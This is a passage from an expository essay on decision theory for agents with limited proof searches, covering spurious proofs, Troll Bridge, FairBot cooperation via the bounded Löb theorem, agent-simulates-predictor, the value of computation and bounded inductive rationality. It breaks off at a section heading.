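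Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying because it makes the agent worse at predicting itself. He also doubts whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule. If T is inconsistent, the agent takes whichever action it checks first, however harmful it is.

An agent without an oracle must also decide how long to look for proofs that it won't take an action. Suppose it searches for these proofs up to m symbols and for proofs about outcomes up to k symbols. Let g be the length of the shortest genuine proof of what action a yields. If a spurious proof of at most k symbols gave a different outcome, joining the two would prove that the agent doesn't take a. The joined proof would have at most k + g + c symbols, where c covers the few extra lines. So the rule rules out every such spurious proof if

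m ≥ k + g + c.

This only requires T to be consistent. If the agent used the rule, its run would be a finite computation, so T could prove which action the agent took. But T would already have proved that the agent doesn't take that action, which would make T inconsistent.

If the genuine proof has length at most k, then m = 2k + c is enough. This still requires a lot of searching, because doubling the length squares the number of strings.

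The rule doesn't help an agent find a genuine proof that is too long for it. Suppose k is 1,000, and the shortest proof of what happens if the agent takes the $5 bill has 200 symbols, while the one for the $10 bill has a million. An m of slightly over a million would stop the agent from finding a spurious proof about the $10 bill. The agent would still take the $5 bill, because it can't prove what happens if it takes the $10 bill. Slepnev objects that k is a "magic constant", which nothing in the world program determines. As shown earlier, no computable function of a theorem's length bounds the length of its proof, so there is no general way to choose a k that is large enough.

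### Probabilities in place of proofs

One might hope to avoid all this by replacing proofs with probabilities. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post showed that this isn't enough. Suppose U() returns 1,000 if the agent takes action 1, and 5 if it takes action 2. A badly behaved probability function gives 99% to each of these statements:

- If A() = 1, then U() = 1.
- If A() = 2, then U() = 5.

The agent expects about 1 from action 1 and about 5 from action 2, so it takes action 2. Both statements are then true, the first because its condition, that the agent takes action 1, is false. Scoring the function by how much probability it gives to false statements would therefore reveal no problem with these two, although relying on them leaves the agent 995 worse off.

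The laws of probability make such statements likely whenever the agent is confident about what it will do:

P(if A() = a, then U() = u) ≥ 1 − P(A() = a).

An agent that is 99% sure it won't take action 1 must assign a probability of at least 99% to every statement about what action 1 would lead to, including statements that contradict each other.

Decision theorists usually use conditional probabilities instead, dividing P(A() = a and U() = u) by P(A() = a). But if the agent is certain that it won't take action a, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. A logically omniscient agent that knows its own source code has this problem with every action it doesn't take.

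Even when a little uncertainty makes the division possible, the answer may not be sensible. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that almost always takes the left path. It might go right if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, but then it would be insane and other things would go wrong too, so it expects going right to turn out badly. If this is its only reason for going left, its reasoning has gone wrong.

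The agent could instead occasionally try each action at random and see what happens. This works only if the agent can't predict when it is about to explore, since otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Even then, exploring can give the wrong answer when others can predict the agent. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer might still hire an agent that occasionally steals at random, but would not hire one that steals as a policy.

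### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) gives a harder problem, based on results by Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or stay. Staying yields a utility of 0, and crossing safely yields 10. If the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. More generally, the troll punishes crossing "for a dumb reason".

PA easily proves that staying yields 0, so suppose that the agent crosses exactly when PA proves that crossing yields 10. Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, U() = −10". PA can reason as follows:

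1. Suppose □B, so that PA proves that crossing yields −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. Then PA has proved that crossing yields 10.
3. From these two results, PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
4. PA also proves that it has proved that crossing yields 10. This is enough to make the agent cross, so PA proves that the agent crosses.
5. PA is therefore inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and U() = −10.
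6. So □B → B.
7. B, by Löb's theorem.

PA proves that crossing yields −10, so if PA is consistent, the agent stays. Demski is bothered by the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up. The agent reasons as if it could make PA inconsistent by crossing. He doesn't object to the decision to stay, since an agent that acts only on proof can't know that PA is consistent and so can't know that the bridge is safe.

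In the version with probabilities, the agent makes a clearly worse decision. It gives probability 0 to anything its logic refutes, and normally takes the action with the higher expected utility, staying if they tie. It also follows a chicken rule, under which it crosses if its probability of crossing is 0. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule.

Suppose the agent's logic proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent crosses anyway. It can't have crossed because of the expected utility, which is −10 for crossing and 0 for staying. So it crossed because of the chicken rule, and the troll blew up the bridge. Löb's theorem again gives a proof that crossing yields −10. The agent becomes certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed, so it stays.

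The size of the loss doesn't change this agent's choice. If the explosion took away only a millionth of a point, the same argument would still lead the agent to stay, though one that weighed the risk would surely cross to gain 10.

Random exploration doesn't help if the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses to explore. Demski says an agent based on logical induction fails too. It may cross safely for a long time and gain 10 each time, then one day find the proof and stop crossing. He omits the proof of this claim.

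### Is the agent's reasoning wrong?

A commenter on *Troll Bridge* pointed out that Demski's written argument applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses, which isn't valid in general. The steps above avoid this because line 6 no longer depends on either assumption. The commenter also objected that the result depends on what the agent does when it finds no useful proof, since an agent that crosses by default escapes the original argument. Demski answered that the troll can also blow up the bridge when the agent crosses by default, though he hadn't checked that proof in detail.

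Other readers thought the agent was reasoning correctly. They argued that an agent that crosses only with a proof that crossing is good must have proved its own consistency in order to cross, so it must be inconsistent, and the troll will blow up the bridge. Demski replied with an example from chess, in which a player sees that moving her queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only bad players make such moves, so if she makes it she will probably bungle the rest. She rejects a winning move because of what making it would suggest about her skill.

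Demski conceded that it can be sensible to expect more mistakes after a foolish-looking move. He still objected to circular cases, in which the move looks foolish only because one expects mistakes to follow it. He allowed that the agent that needs proof might not reason this way, but thought the agent with probabilities did, since it has no independent reason to be certain that crossing is bad.

Another reader suggested that the agent's conclusion is right for someone watching it, but that the agent shouldn't use the same inference to decide whether to cross. An observer who knows the code and sees the agent start to cross should infer that something is wrong with its logic and expect an explosion. Demski makes a similar point when he compares the problem to the Smoking Lesion, a standard example in decision theory in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking itself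 is harmless. Someone might refuse to smoke because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, but refusing doesn't change whether she has it.

Several readers thought that a logically uncertain agent would cross, since it could be 99% confident that the bridge was safe. Demski answered that such an agent still has to believe a proof once it finds one. One reader objected that Löb's theorem in its usual form doesn't apply to an agent that can find only finitely many proofs. Demski agreed that the bounded case needs extra assumptions, because the agent might not find the right proof, but he expected the argument to work with them.

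An agent might also avoid the proof by deciding to cross and then not thinking about it further. Demski objected that the agent needs to think for some time before its other beliefs are reliable, and the proof is short, so the agent may well find it before deciding to stop.

### Logical counterfactuals

The agents above need an account of what would happen if they took an action that, as a matter of logic, they don't take. This is called a logical counterfactual, and *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) presents the idea as one of two promising directions for research on decision theory. The ordinary "if … then" of logic can't provide this account, because every statement of the form "if the agent takes this action, then …" is true when the agent doesn't take the action.

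Someone outside the problem can easily avoid this by imagining a different program in the agent's place and working out what U() would return. Benson-Tilsen notes that an agent could do the same by proving theorems about every possible policy, and would get the right answers in his simple worlds. But he wanted to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by reasoning, and such agents need to know what follows from their own program acting in a certain way. In Newcomb's problem, for example, an agent will take both boxes if it imagines replacing only the program that picks them up, and not the one that predicts its choice.

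Proof length may not reliably separate genuine counterfactuals from spurious ones. A commenter on Slepnev's 2011 post suggested rejecting "if P, then Q" when proving that P is false, or that Q is true, takes less work than proving the conditional. Slepnev answered that he could tweak the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, and then use Löb's theorem to construct cases where the test fails. Whether an agent behaves well would then depend on details of the proof system that have nothing to do with the decision.

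Scott Garrabrant made an informal conjecture of the same kind. Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* answers it with an example that has almost the same structure as Troll Bridge. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while any other action yields 5. PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0, by an argument based on Gödel's second theorem. But PA can't prove that the agent doesn't take action 1, because if PA were inconsistent, the agent's proof search would succeed and it would take that action. A test that looks for short refutations of the condition would therefore find none and accept the conditional. Yet PA is consistent, so 0 seems the wrong value for action 1.

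In a later discussion of Troll Bridge, Demski proposed that agents should learn counterfactuals from experience instead of deducing them. An agent's expectations about an action would have to match what happens when it takes that action, but they wouldn't have to follow from its theorems when it doesn't take it. An agent that had safely crossed many similar bridges could then still expect 10 from crossing, even if it proved that crossing yields −10. A critic found it troubling that an agent would ignore something it had proved. Demski accepted this because an agent whose expectations always follow its proofs won't cross the bridge.

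## What happens when agents with limited proof searches reason about each other?

Two agents that can read each other's source code and prove things about it can cooperate where standard game theory predicts that both will defect. They can do so even if their proof searches are limited, provided the limits are high enough. But a higher limit sometimes leaves an agent worse off.

### Programs that read each other's source

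In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses a version in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gains a player one point whatever the other does, so standard game theory recommends that both defect if the game is played only once.

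In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which people submit programs to play for them, and each program reads the other's source code before it moves. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither person could gain by submitting a different one. For example, suppose both people submit the same program, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Each gets 2, and a person who switched to a program that isn't an exact copy would get at most 1. But adding a comment to one copy's code makes both defect.

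FairBot looks at what the opponent does instead of how its author wrote it:

```
FairBot(k), given the opponent's source code:
    search for a proof in T, of at most k symbols, of
        "the opponent cooperates with FairBot(k)"
    if the search found one: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

If T proves only true statements about what programs do, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects. It does cooperate with a program that always cooperates, if k is large enough to allow the short proof that the program cooperates.

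Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other when k is large, though this is harder to see. Each needs a proof that the other cooperates, and neither is instructed to go first, so it can seem that both searches must run out and both copies defect. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what the copies would do, and after five minutes of discussion around 95% expected defection.

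### Why two FairBots cooperate

Mihály Bárász, Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues first proved this for a FairBot with no limit on its search, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives a short version of the proof. Let φ be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If φ has a proof, each FairBot eventually finds the proof it needs and cooperates, so φ is true. T can prove this implication, □φ → φ, so by Löb's theorem T proves φ.

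An unlimited FairBot runs forever if there is no proof to find, so it can't play against every opponent. Löb's theorem in its usual form doesn't help with a limited one, because it says nothing about the length of the proof of φ. Critch's parametric bounded Löb theorem does. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, such as "FairBot(k) cooperates with itself", and let f(k) be a computable limit on proof length. If

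T proves that, for every k, □_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k),

then there is a threshold K such that

T proves that, for every k > K, p(k).

The theorem requires that T can represent computable functions, write the number k in about log k symbols, and use abbreviations in proofs. The limit f(k) also has to be large compared with the length of a proof that a proof exists. Let E(n) be a bound such that, whenever φ has a proof of at most n symbols, T can prove □_n φ in at most E(n) symbols. T must also be able to prove that E has this property. For every constant c, f(k) must eventually exceed any fixed multiple of E(c log k). If E(n) is proportional to n, f(k) only has to outgrow log k.

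The proof adapts that of Löb's theorem and keeps track of lengths. Critch picks a function g(k) that outgrows log k but is small enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k). The diagonal lemma supplies a statement S(k) that T proves equivalent to "if S(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)". T can then reason as follows about every large enough k:

1. Suppose S(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols.
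2. Then T can prove that it has one, in at most E(g(k)) symbols.
3. Joining the two proofs gives a proof of p(k) with about g(k) + E(g(k)) symbols, plus a multiple of log k. This is less than f(k).
4. So p(k) is true, by the assumption of the theorem.
5. Lines 1 to 4 show that if S(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k). This is S(k) itself.
6. The argument so far is a single proof that covers every large k. Applying it to a particular k adds only about log k symbols, so S(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols.
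7. So p(k), by 5 and 6.

Line 6 keeps the argument within the limit. The general proof has a fixed length, so only the space needed to write down k grows, and even 10^100 takes only 333 binary digits.

FairBot satisfies the assumption with f(k) = k. If "FairBot(k) cooperates with itself" has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot(k) finds it and cooperates, and T can prove this for all k at once, so two copies with a large enough k cooperate. They also form a program equilibrium, because a program that defects against FairBot gets a payoff of at most 1. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives the same equilibrium for the unlimited FairBot.

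Many people find the sentence S(k) mysterious. Critch and colleagues conjecture that Löb's theorem has a more direct proof, which begins "this proof is a proof of C". It would follow that C has a proof and, by the theorem's assumption, that C is true. *Open technical problem*, a post about this conjecture, suggests building the proof like a quine, a program that prints its own source code.

### How large the budget has to be

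Nobody seems to have calculated an explicit threshold K for a standard theory. Levine lists this as an open problem and suggests starting with a weak theory and two particular agents, then tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate.

Much depends on E. Critch thought it reasonable to expect E(n) to be proportional to n in practical systems, because checking a line of a proof takes time proportional to its length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* proves that a polynomial of degree 16 is enough for E in a version of PA, and checks the whole argument in the proof assistant Lean. Language models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean, 96,000 of which are for this bound.

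Degree 16 is enough for the theorem, since any power of log k eventually falls below k, but it isn't much use for setting a proof budget. If we ignore all constants and treat the bound as the actual proof length, k stays above (log₂ k)^16 only once it passes about 3.5 × 10^32, and no agent could write a proof that long. The actual length may be far shorter.

A search through all strings also takes time exponential in k. Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, so two FairBots that tried the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. They leave open whether a practical version could run on an ordinary computer. Another approach avoids proofs by having each program run the other's code and copy its move. Each program sometimes acts without running the other, so that the two don't run each other forever.

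Critch proved that two FairBots with different budgets, FairBot(m) and FairBot(n), cooperate whenever m and n both exceed some threshold, if each may search further when its opponent's source code is longer. They need this allowance because a proof about the opponent has to mention the opponent's budget, and an agent limited to 1,000 symbols can't write down a 2,000-digit budget. If E(n) is proportional to n, an allowance of seven times the square of the opponent's source code length is enough. The result also covers programs with different designs, as long as each cooperates whenever it could find a proof that its opponent cooperates.

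The agents can cooperate without being certain of each other. Critch and colleagues describe a variant that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. For large k and q of at least one half, two of these agents both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 98% when q is 99%.

### Agents that defect because they can prove more

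CUPOD(k), short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects against it. Critch and colleagues show that for large k, two copies of CUPOD(k) defect against each other, even though CUPOD(k) never defects against a cooperator and looks friendlier than FairBot. The proof is the one for FairBot with "defects" in place of "cooperates". It uses the fact that if there is a short proof that they defect, they find it and defect. With a budget of ten symbols, they would find no proof and would both cooperate, and each would score one point more than with the larger budget.

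Another agent, CIMCIC, cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". The bounded Löb theorem shows that CIMCIC cooperates with FairBot and with another CIMCIC, even though each CIMCIC is ready to cooperate only if the other will.

DIMCID defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* shows that it defects even against a program that always cooperates, though Critch and colleagues had expected it to cooperate. Any proof that DIMCID defects can be extended by a few lines to prove the conditional, because "I cooperate" is then false. DIMCID would find the extended proof and defect, so by the bounded Löb theorem, it defects against every opponent once k is large enough. The proof of the conditional is spurious, like those that misled the agent with the two bills. FairBot and DIMCID therefore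 defect against each other, which resolves a question that Critch and colleagues had listed as open.

### Proving that a search will fail

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when FairBot(k) plays against CUPOD(k), FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. Swapping cooperation and defection turns each program into the other, which suggests that they take opposite actions. If they do, FairBot must be the one that defects, because it never cooperates when its opponent defects. This argument isn't yet a proof, because T might treat the symbols for the two actions differently.

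*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* proves the conjecture for a theory that treats cooperation and defection symmetrically. An axiom sets one action to 0 and the other to 1 without specifying which is which. Swapping the two action symbols throughout a proof therefore gives another proof of the same length. This means FairBot finds a proof that CUPOD cooperates exactly when CUPOD finds a proof that FairBot defects. If both searches succeeded, FairBot would cooperate and CUPOD would defect, so FairBot would have proved a false statement. Both searches therefore fail for every search limit k. The argument doesn't cover theories without this symmetry.

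It is usually much harder to show that an agent acts a certain way because its search fails. We can turn Parikh's sentence into a program that searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it defects against itself. The program cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise. It does defect, but as with Parikh's sentence, no proof of at most k symbols shows this.

FairBot runs into this difficulty with a program that cooperates unless it can prove, in at most k symbols, that its opponent is CUPOD(k). Against FairBot, that search fails and the program cooperates. To cooperate in return, FairBot needs a proof of at most k symbols that the search fails. If T had a short enough contradiction, the search would succeed, because anything can be proved from a contradiction. FairBot's proof could therefore be turned into a proof in T, of only slightly more than k symbols, that T has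 no contradiction of up to slightly fewer than k symbols. Pudlák's upper bound on the length of such proofs is a fixed power of k, and it seems to be an open question whether about k symbols could be enough.

Of the 78 pairings among twelve programs in the Lean proofs, 69 have a proved outcome and nine depend on questions of this kind. In one of these nine, CUPOD against CIMCIC, three of the four possible outcomes remain open.

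The theory of unlimited agents avoids the problem, and Bárász and colleagues found an algorithm that computes the outcome for a class of these agents in finite time. One of their agents, PrudentBot, cooperates if it proves both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. It therefore exploits programs that always cooperate. To prove that an opponent's search will fail, PrudentBot reasons in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. A limited version exists, but whether two copies of it cooperate depends on the same unsettled question about proof length.

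The same work includes simulations in which each program sees only a partial signal of its opponent's identity. Programs that earned more became more common over time. With one kind of signal and fairly cautious programs, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. This sharp threshold depends on the eight programs chosen and on an assumption about the undecided pairings. With the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to cooperation, but without a single threshold.

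### An agent that can compute its predictor's output

Critch compares two FairBots to Newcomb's problem. Suppose they run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment, so neither printout can affect the other. No program can get 3 points from FairBot, because FairBot has already reasoned from its opponent's code, much as Newcomb's predictor does. Someone who considers only causal effects might still advise one of them to defect to collect 3 points.

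The predictor in Newcomb's problem is usually a stronger reasoner than the agent. Gary Drescher described a case with a weaker predictor, known as "agent simulates predictor". Vladimir Slepnev formalized the case and presented it on LessWrong in *Example decision theory problem*. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes it as a problem in which more computing power seems to hurt the agent.

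The boxes and payoffs are the same as before, but the predictor can't run the agent's program and can only reason about it. The agent has enough computing power to work out what the predictor did, and it treats the answer as settled. If the second box is empty, taking both boxes yields $1,000 instead of nothing. If it is full, taking both yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. So the agent takes both. The predictor can foresee this, so it leaves the second box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A one-line program that always takes only the second box would get $1,000,000.

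We can make this exact with the agent from the five-and-ten problem that collects every proof of at most m symbols about what its actions yield, then takes the action with the best proved outcome. The predictor fills the second box only if it finds a proof in T, of at most n symbols, that the agent takes only that box. We assume that T is sound and keep n fixed.

Suppose first that m is large enough for a proof that reproduces the predictor's whole search. If the second box holds X dollars, the agent proves that taking it alone yields X and that taking both yields X + 1,000. It would take the second box alone only if it also proved that doing so yields more than X + 1,000. T would then prove two different outcomes for that action, and hence that the agent doesn't take it. Since the agent would take it, T would have proved something false. So if T is sound, the agent takes both boxes, the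 predictor finds no proof that it takes only one, and X is 0.

Now suppose that m is small enough for a complete record of the agent's run to fit into a proof of n symbols. T can prove that if the agent takes only the second box, the predictor will find a proof of this and fill the box. The argument is short, so unless m is tiny, the agent learns that taking the second box alone yields $1,000,000. To prefer both boxes, it would have to prove that they yield $1,001,000. It would then take both and the second box would be full, so the predictor would have proved the false statement that the agent takes only the second box. The agent therefore takes only the second box and gets $1,000,000.

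Increasing m therefore reduces the same agent's winnings from $1,000,000 to $1,000, though neither argument covers the budgets in between. The stronger agent's deductions are correct, since the box is empty and taking it alone would yield nothing. But the box is empty because the agent, once it has computed X, uses X in a way that guarantees it will take both boxes. The weaker agent can't compute X separately, so it has to reason about how the prediction depends on its own choice.

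One answer is to make the agent more like FairBot, so that it takes only the second box if it proves that the predictor fills that box, and otherwise takes both. The agent and the predictor are then two FairBots with unequal budgets, and by Critch's theorem the agent gets $1,000,000 if both budgets are large enough and include the allowance for the other's length. But this agent has to ignore an easy proof that taking both boxes would yield $1,001,000, and a rule of taking the action with the best proved outcome gives it no reason to ignore that proof.

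An unmodified agent might also find a short self-referential proof in favour of taking one box before it works out the predictor's output. This helps only if the agent then stops searching, because the argument above applies to any agent that goes on to collect the rest of the proofs.

The predictor here rewards any agent that it can prove will take one box, whatever method the agent uses. I'm therefore not convinced by some people's objection that the problem is unfair because the payoff depends on how the agent decides, as it would if someone paid agents for choosing in alphabetical order. FairBot similarly cooperates only with opponents whose cooperation it can verify, and a weaker reasoner often has no better way to protect itself.

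A different objection is that the agent's program fixed its decision before the agent began to simulate the predictor. On this view, the real choice was which program to run, and that choice is an ordinary Newcomb's problem in which one should pick a program that takes one box. An agent could make this choice itself by committing to a policy before computing what the predictor did, but it would then have to decide how much to compute before committing.

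## When should an agent stop searching for a proof, and should it always act on what it has proved?

An agent should stop searching for a proof when the likely benefit of searching further no longer justifies the time and computation. If it finds a proof, it should nearly always act on it. The disputed cases are those where someone has predicted how the agent would respond to the proof, because an agent that would ignore certain facts can then do better on average than one that uses everything it knows.

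### What a computation is worth

In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), Savage imagined a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if this cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without paradox. Hacking replied that the difficulty is entirely general.

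Suppose a ticket costs $0.15 and pays $1 if a certain distant digit of π is 7. An agent that gives this a probability of 10% expects to lose $0.05 by buying the ticket, so it declines. If it computed the digit first, it would buy the ticket only if the digit was 7, and would then gain $0.85. At a probability of 10%, the computation is worth 0.1 × $0.85 = $0.085, and the agent should do it only if it costs less than that.

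Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this into a general theory in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) and a book of the same year. Let b be the agent's present beliefs, b′ its beliefs after a computation c, and U(a | b) the utility it expects from action a. If the agent will act right after the computation, the value of c is

VOC(c) = E[max_a U(a | b′)] − max_a U(a | b) − cost(c),

where E is the average over the possible results of c. The agent does the most valuable computation, then looks again, and acts when no computation has a positive value.

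The same rule can tell an agent when to give up on a proof. Suppose a proof of φ is worth $100 and a day of searching costs $1. The agent gives a probability of 50% to there being a proof that its methods can find, and if there is one, each day's search has a 10% chance of finding it. The first day's search is worth $5. After d days without success, the probability that there is still a proof to find is

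0.9^d / (1 + 0.9^d),

and the next day's search is worth ten dollars times this. It is worth $1.08 after 20 days and $0.99 after 21, so the agent stops after 21 days. It hasn't shown that φ has no proof, and it still gives a probability of almost 10% to there being one within reach.

An agent that looks only one computation ahead can stop too soon. Suppose the ticket costs $0.25, and the agent can pay two cents to find out whether the digit is odd, then another two cents to find out which digit it is. Learning that the digit is odd raises the probability of a 7 to only 20%, so the agent would still decline the ticket, and the first step alone would lose two cents. But an agent that took the first step, and then the second only if the digit was odd, would gain 4.5 cents on average after paying for the computations.

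*Learning to select computations* (2017) treats thinking as a sequence of decisions and defines the value of a computation on the assumption that the agent continues optimally afterwards. The states are the agent's beliefs, each computation carries a penalty, and one extra move ends the thinking and takes the action that looks best. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) reports that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, but that one-step rules still outperform planners that do not consider which computations to do.

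Researchers now apply the rule to language models, as in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024). *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), which studies agents that operate graphical interfaces, adds that thinking and acting aren't always separate, since a software tool may both return information and change something in the world.

The formula also needs probabilities for the results of computations that the agent hasn't done, such as the 50% and 10% above. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that estimates made with bounded computation can't be expected to obey the laws of probability, because obeying them takes computation too. Good called such estimates "dynamic probabilities" in 1977. Many later theories of bounded rationality still assume that an agent has ordinary probabilities for the outputs of unfinished computations.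 Logical induction supplies probabilities that are reliable in the long run, but it doesn't estimate how much computation a particular task will need.

### Deciding how long to decide

Before computing the digit, the agent has to work out whether the computation is worth doing, which also takes time. It could first consider whether working that out is worthwhile, and so on forever.

The gain from further deliberation is limited, however. Suppose the agent thinks that computing the digit for the $0.15 ticket is equally likely to cost 2 cents or 20 cents. The average is 11 cents, more than the 8.5 cents the answer is worth, so it would not compute. If it could find out the cost in advance, it would compute only when the cost was 2 cents, gaining 6.5 cents half the time. Finding out the cost is therefore worth 3.25 cents. However many layers of deliberation the agent adds, none can be worth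 more than the 8.5 cents it would gain by learning the digit for free. It can therefore follow a fixed rule that takes little computation at some level and lose little.

Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, studied how to divide a fixed amount of time between planning a computation and carrying it out. Too much planning leaves too little time for the solution. Their approach makes this trade-off explicit, but calculating the best division also takes time.

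A different answer is to let the designer do this thinking. Good distinguished perfect, or "type I", rationality from "type II" rationality, which takes into account the resources that deliberation uses. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, developed the related idea of bounded optimality. An agent is boundedly optimal if its program does at least as well as any other program that could run on the same machine in the same environment. If "stop after 21 days" belongs to the best program available, the agent is right to follow it without having to justify it. This ends the regress, but the designer has to find the best program, which is usually very hard.

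### Learning which advice to trust

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) require less of an agent in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions and only has to learn to make them well in the long run.

On each round t, the agent chooses from a finite set of options, states an estimate e_t of its reward, and then receives a reward r_t between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a rule that specifies a recommended option and a promised reward h_t for each round. The agent considers a fixed class of hypotheses, such as all those computable within a certain time. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions.

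- It does not overestimate: the average of e_t − r_t over the first T rounds has no limit points above zero as T grows.
- It covers every hypothesis in the class. The agent "rejects" a hypothesis on any round when h_t is greater than e_t. If it does this infinitely often, it must also test the hypothesis by following its recommendation on some set M of rounds, and the hypothesis must do badly on those tests.

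Doing badly means that the record

the sum of r_t − h_t over the rounds in M up to T

falls without limit as T runs through the rounds on which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

For example, suppose that on each round the agent can keep x_t dollars or exchange them for a ticket that pays $1 if a new distant digit of π is 7. One hypothesis always recommends keeping the money and promises x_t. Its record is always zero, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least x_t. Another hypothesis always recommends the ticket and promises nine cents. If one digit in ten is a 7 and the agent can't choose tests on which 7s are less common, this hypothesis gains about a cent per test. The agent must eventually stop rejecting it too, along with hypotheses that promise 9.9 cents, 9.99 cents and so on.

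The agent's estimates therefore approach or exceed the larger of x_t and ten cents. Since it can't overestimate, it has to earn that much on average. If it can't predict the digits, it must take the ticket when x_t is below ten cents and keep the money when x_t is above, on all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. At a price of 15 cents, for example, it learns to decline the ticket.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version, using much the same notion of pseudorandomness as in logical induction. If an option's payoffs are pseudorandom for every selection rule within the agent's time limit, and a program can compute their means quickly, the agent earns at least those means on average in the limit. If an option guarantees a reward, and a program can efficiently identify that option, the agent comes to earn at least that reward. The agent therefore can't lose money forever to a Dutch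 book when it could have declined the bets.

### An auction between hypotheses

The algorithm that meets these conditions is much simpler than the one for logical induction. Each hypothesis has a wealth, which starts at zero, and bids the smaller of its promise and its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward, so hypotheses that promise too much lose their wealth and can no longer bid high.

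Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so that it eventually gets another chance. In one example, the ith hypothesis receives 1/(n × i²) on round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, but the combined allowance for all hypotheses on each round shrinks to zero. The agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance, which is about 24 after a million rounds, or an average of 0.000024 per round.

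That is a good bound on overconfidence, but learning can be extremely slow. Suppose the thousandth hypothesis has found an option that pays $1 every round, while an earlier one reliably earns ten cents and bids that much. The thousandth hypothesis can't win until its allowance adds up to ten cents, and the number of rounds this takes has more than 43,000 digits. An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) would reduce this to about 2.5 billion rounds, but the bound on overestimation after a million rounds would be more than a hundred times as large.

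The agent also needs slightly more time than the hypotheses it considers. If it could run within their time limit, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would reject this hypothesis whenever it had more than one option and estimated its reward at less than 1. But it could never test the hypothesis, because the hypothesis would always recommend an option the agent didn't choose.

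### Why it needs no proofs about untaken actions

The reward on each round exists only for the option the agent takes. The two conditions don't refer to what other options would have yielded, so there is no counterfactual for a spurious proof to get wrong. In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the agent takes the $5 bill every time and expects $5. A hypothesis that recommends the $10 bill and promises $10 then outpromises the agent, so the agent has to try the $10 bill even if there is a proof that doing so would yield nothing.

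This also makes sense of a problem in which a logically omniscient agent contradicts itself. Option A pays 0.5. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew both payoffs and always took the better option would take B if it took A and A if it took B. A BRIA gets 0 every time it takes B and 0.5 every time it takes A, so it learns to take A.

Many learning theories judge an agent by its regret, which is how much more it would have earned from other options. Oesterheld and colleagues show why they don't. Let p be the probability that the agent takes option 1, and suppose that someone who knows p sets the payoffs as follows:

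option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 pays p/4 more than option 1.

In this variant of Newcomb's problem, an agent that always takes option 1 gets a reward of 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because option 2 would have given 1. An agent that always takes option 2 gets only 0.25 and has no regret, so minimising regret means minimising the reward. BRIAs learn to take one box in the usual version of Newcomb's problem.

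The promises are also necessary, because an agent that followed whichever policy had earned more in tests could mislead itself by testing a good policy on rounds with poor options and a bad policy on rounds with good ones. A promise sets a separate standard for each round, so a policy doesn't lose credit for facing poor options.

### What two such agents can learn to do

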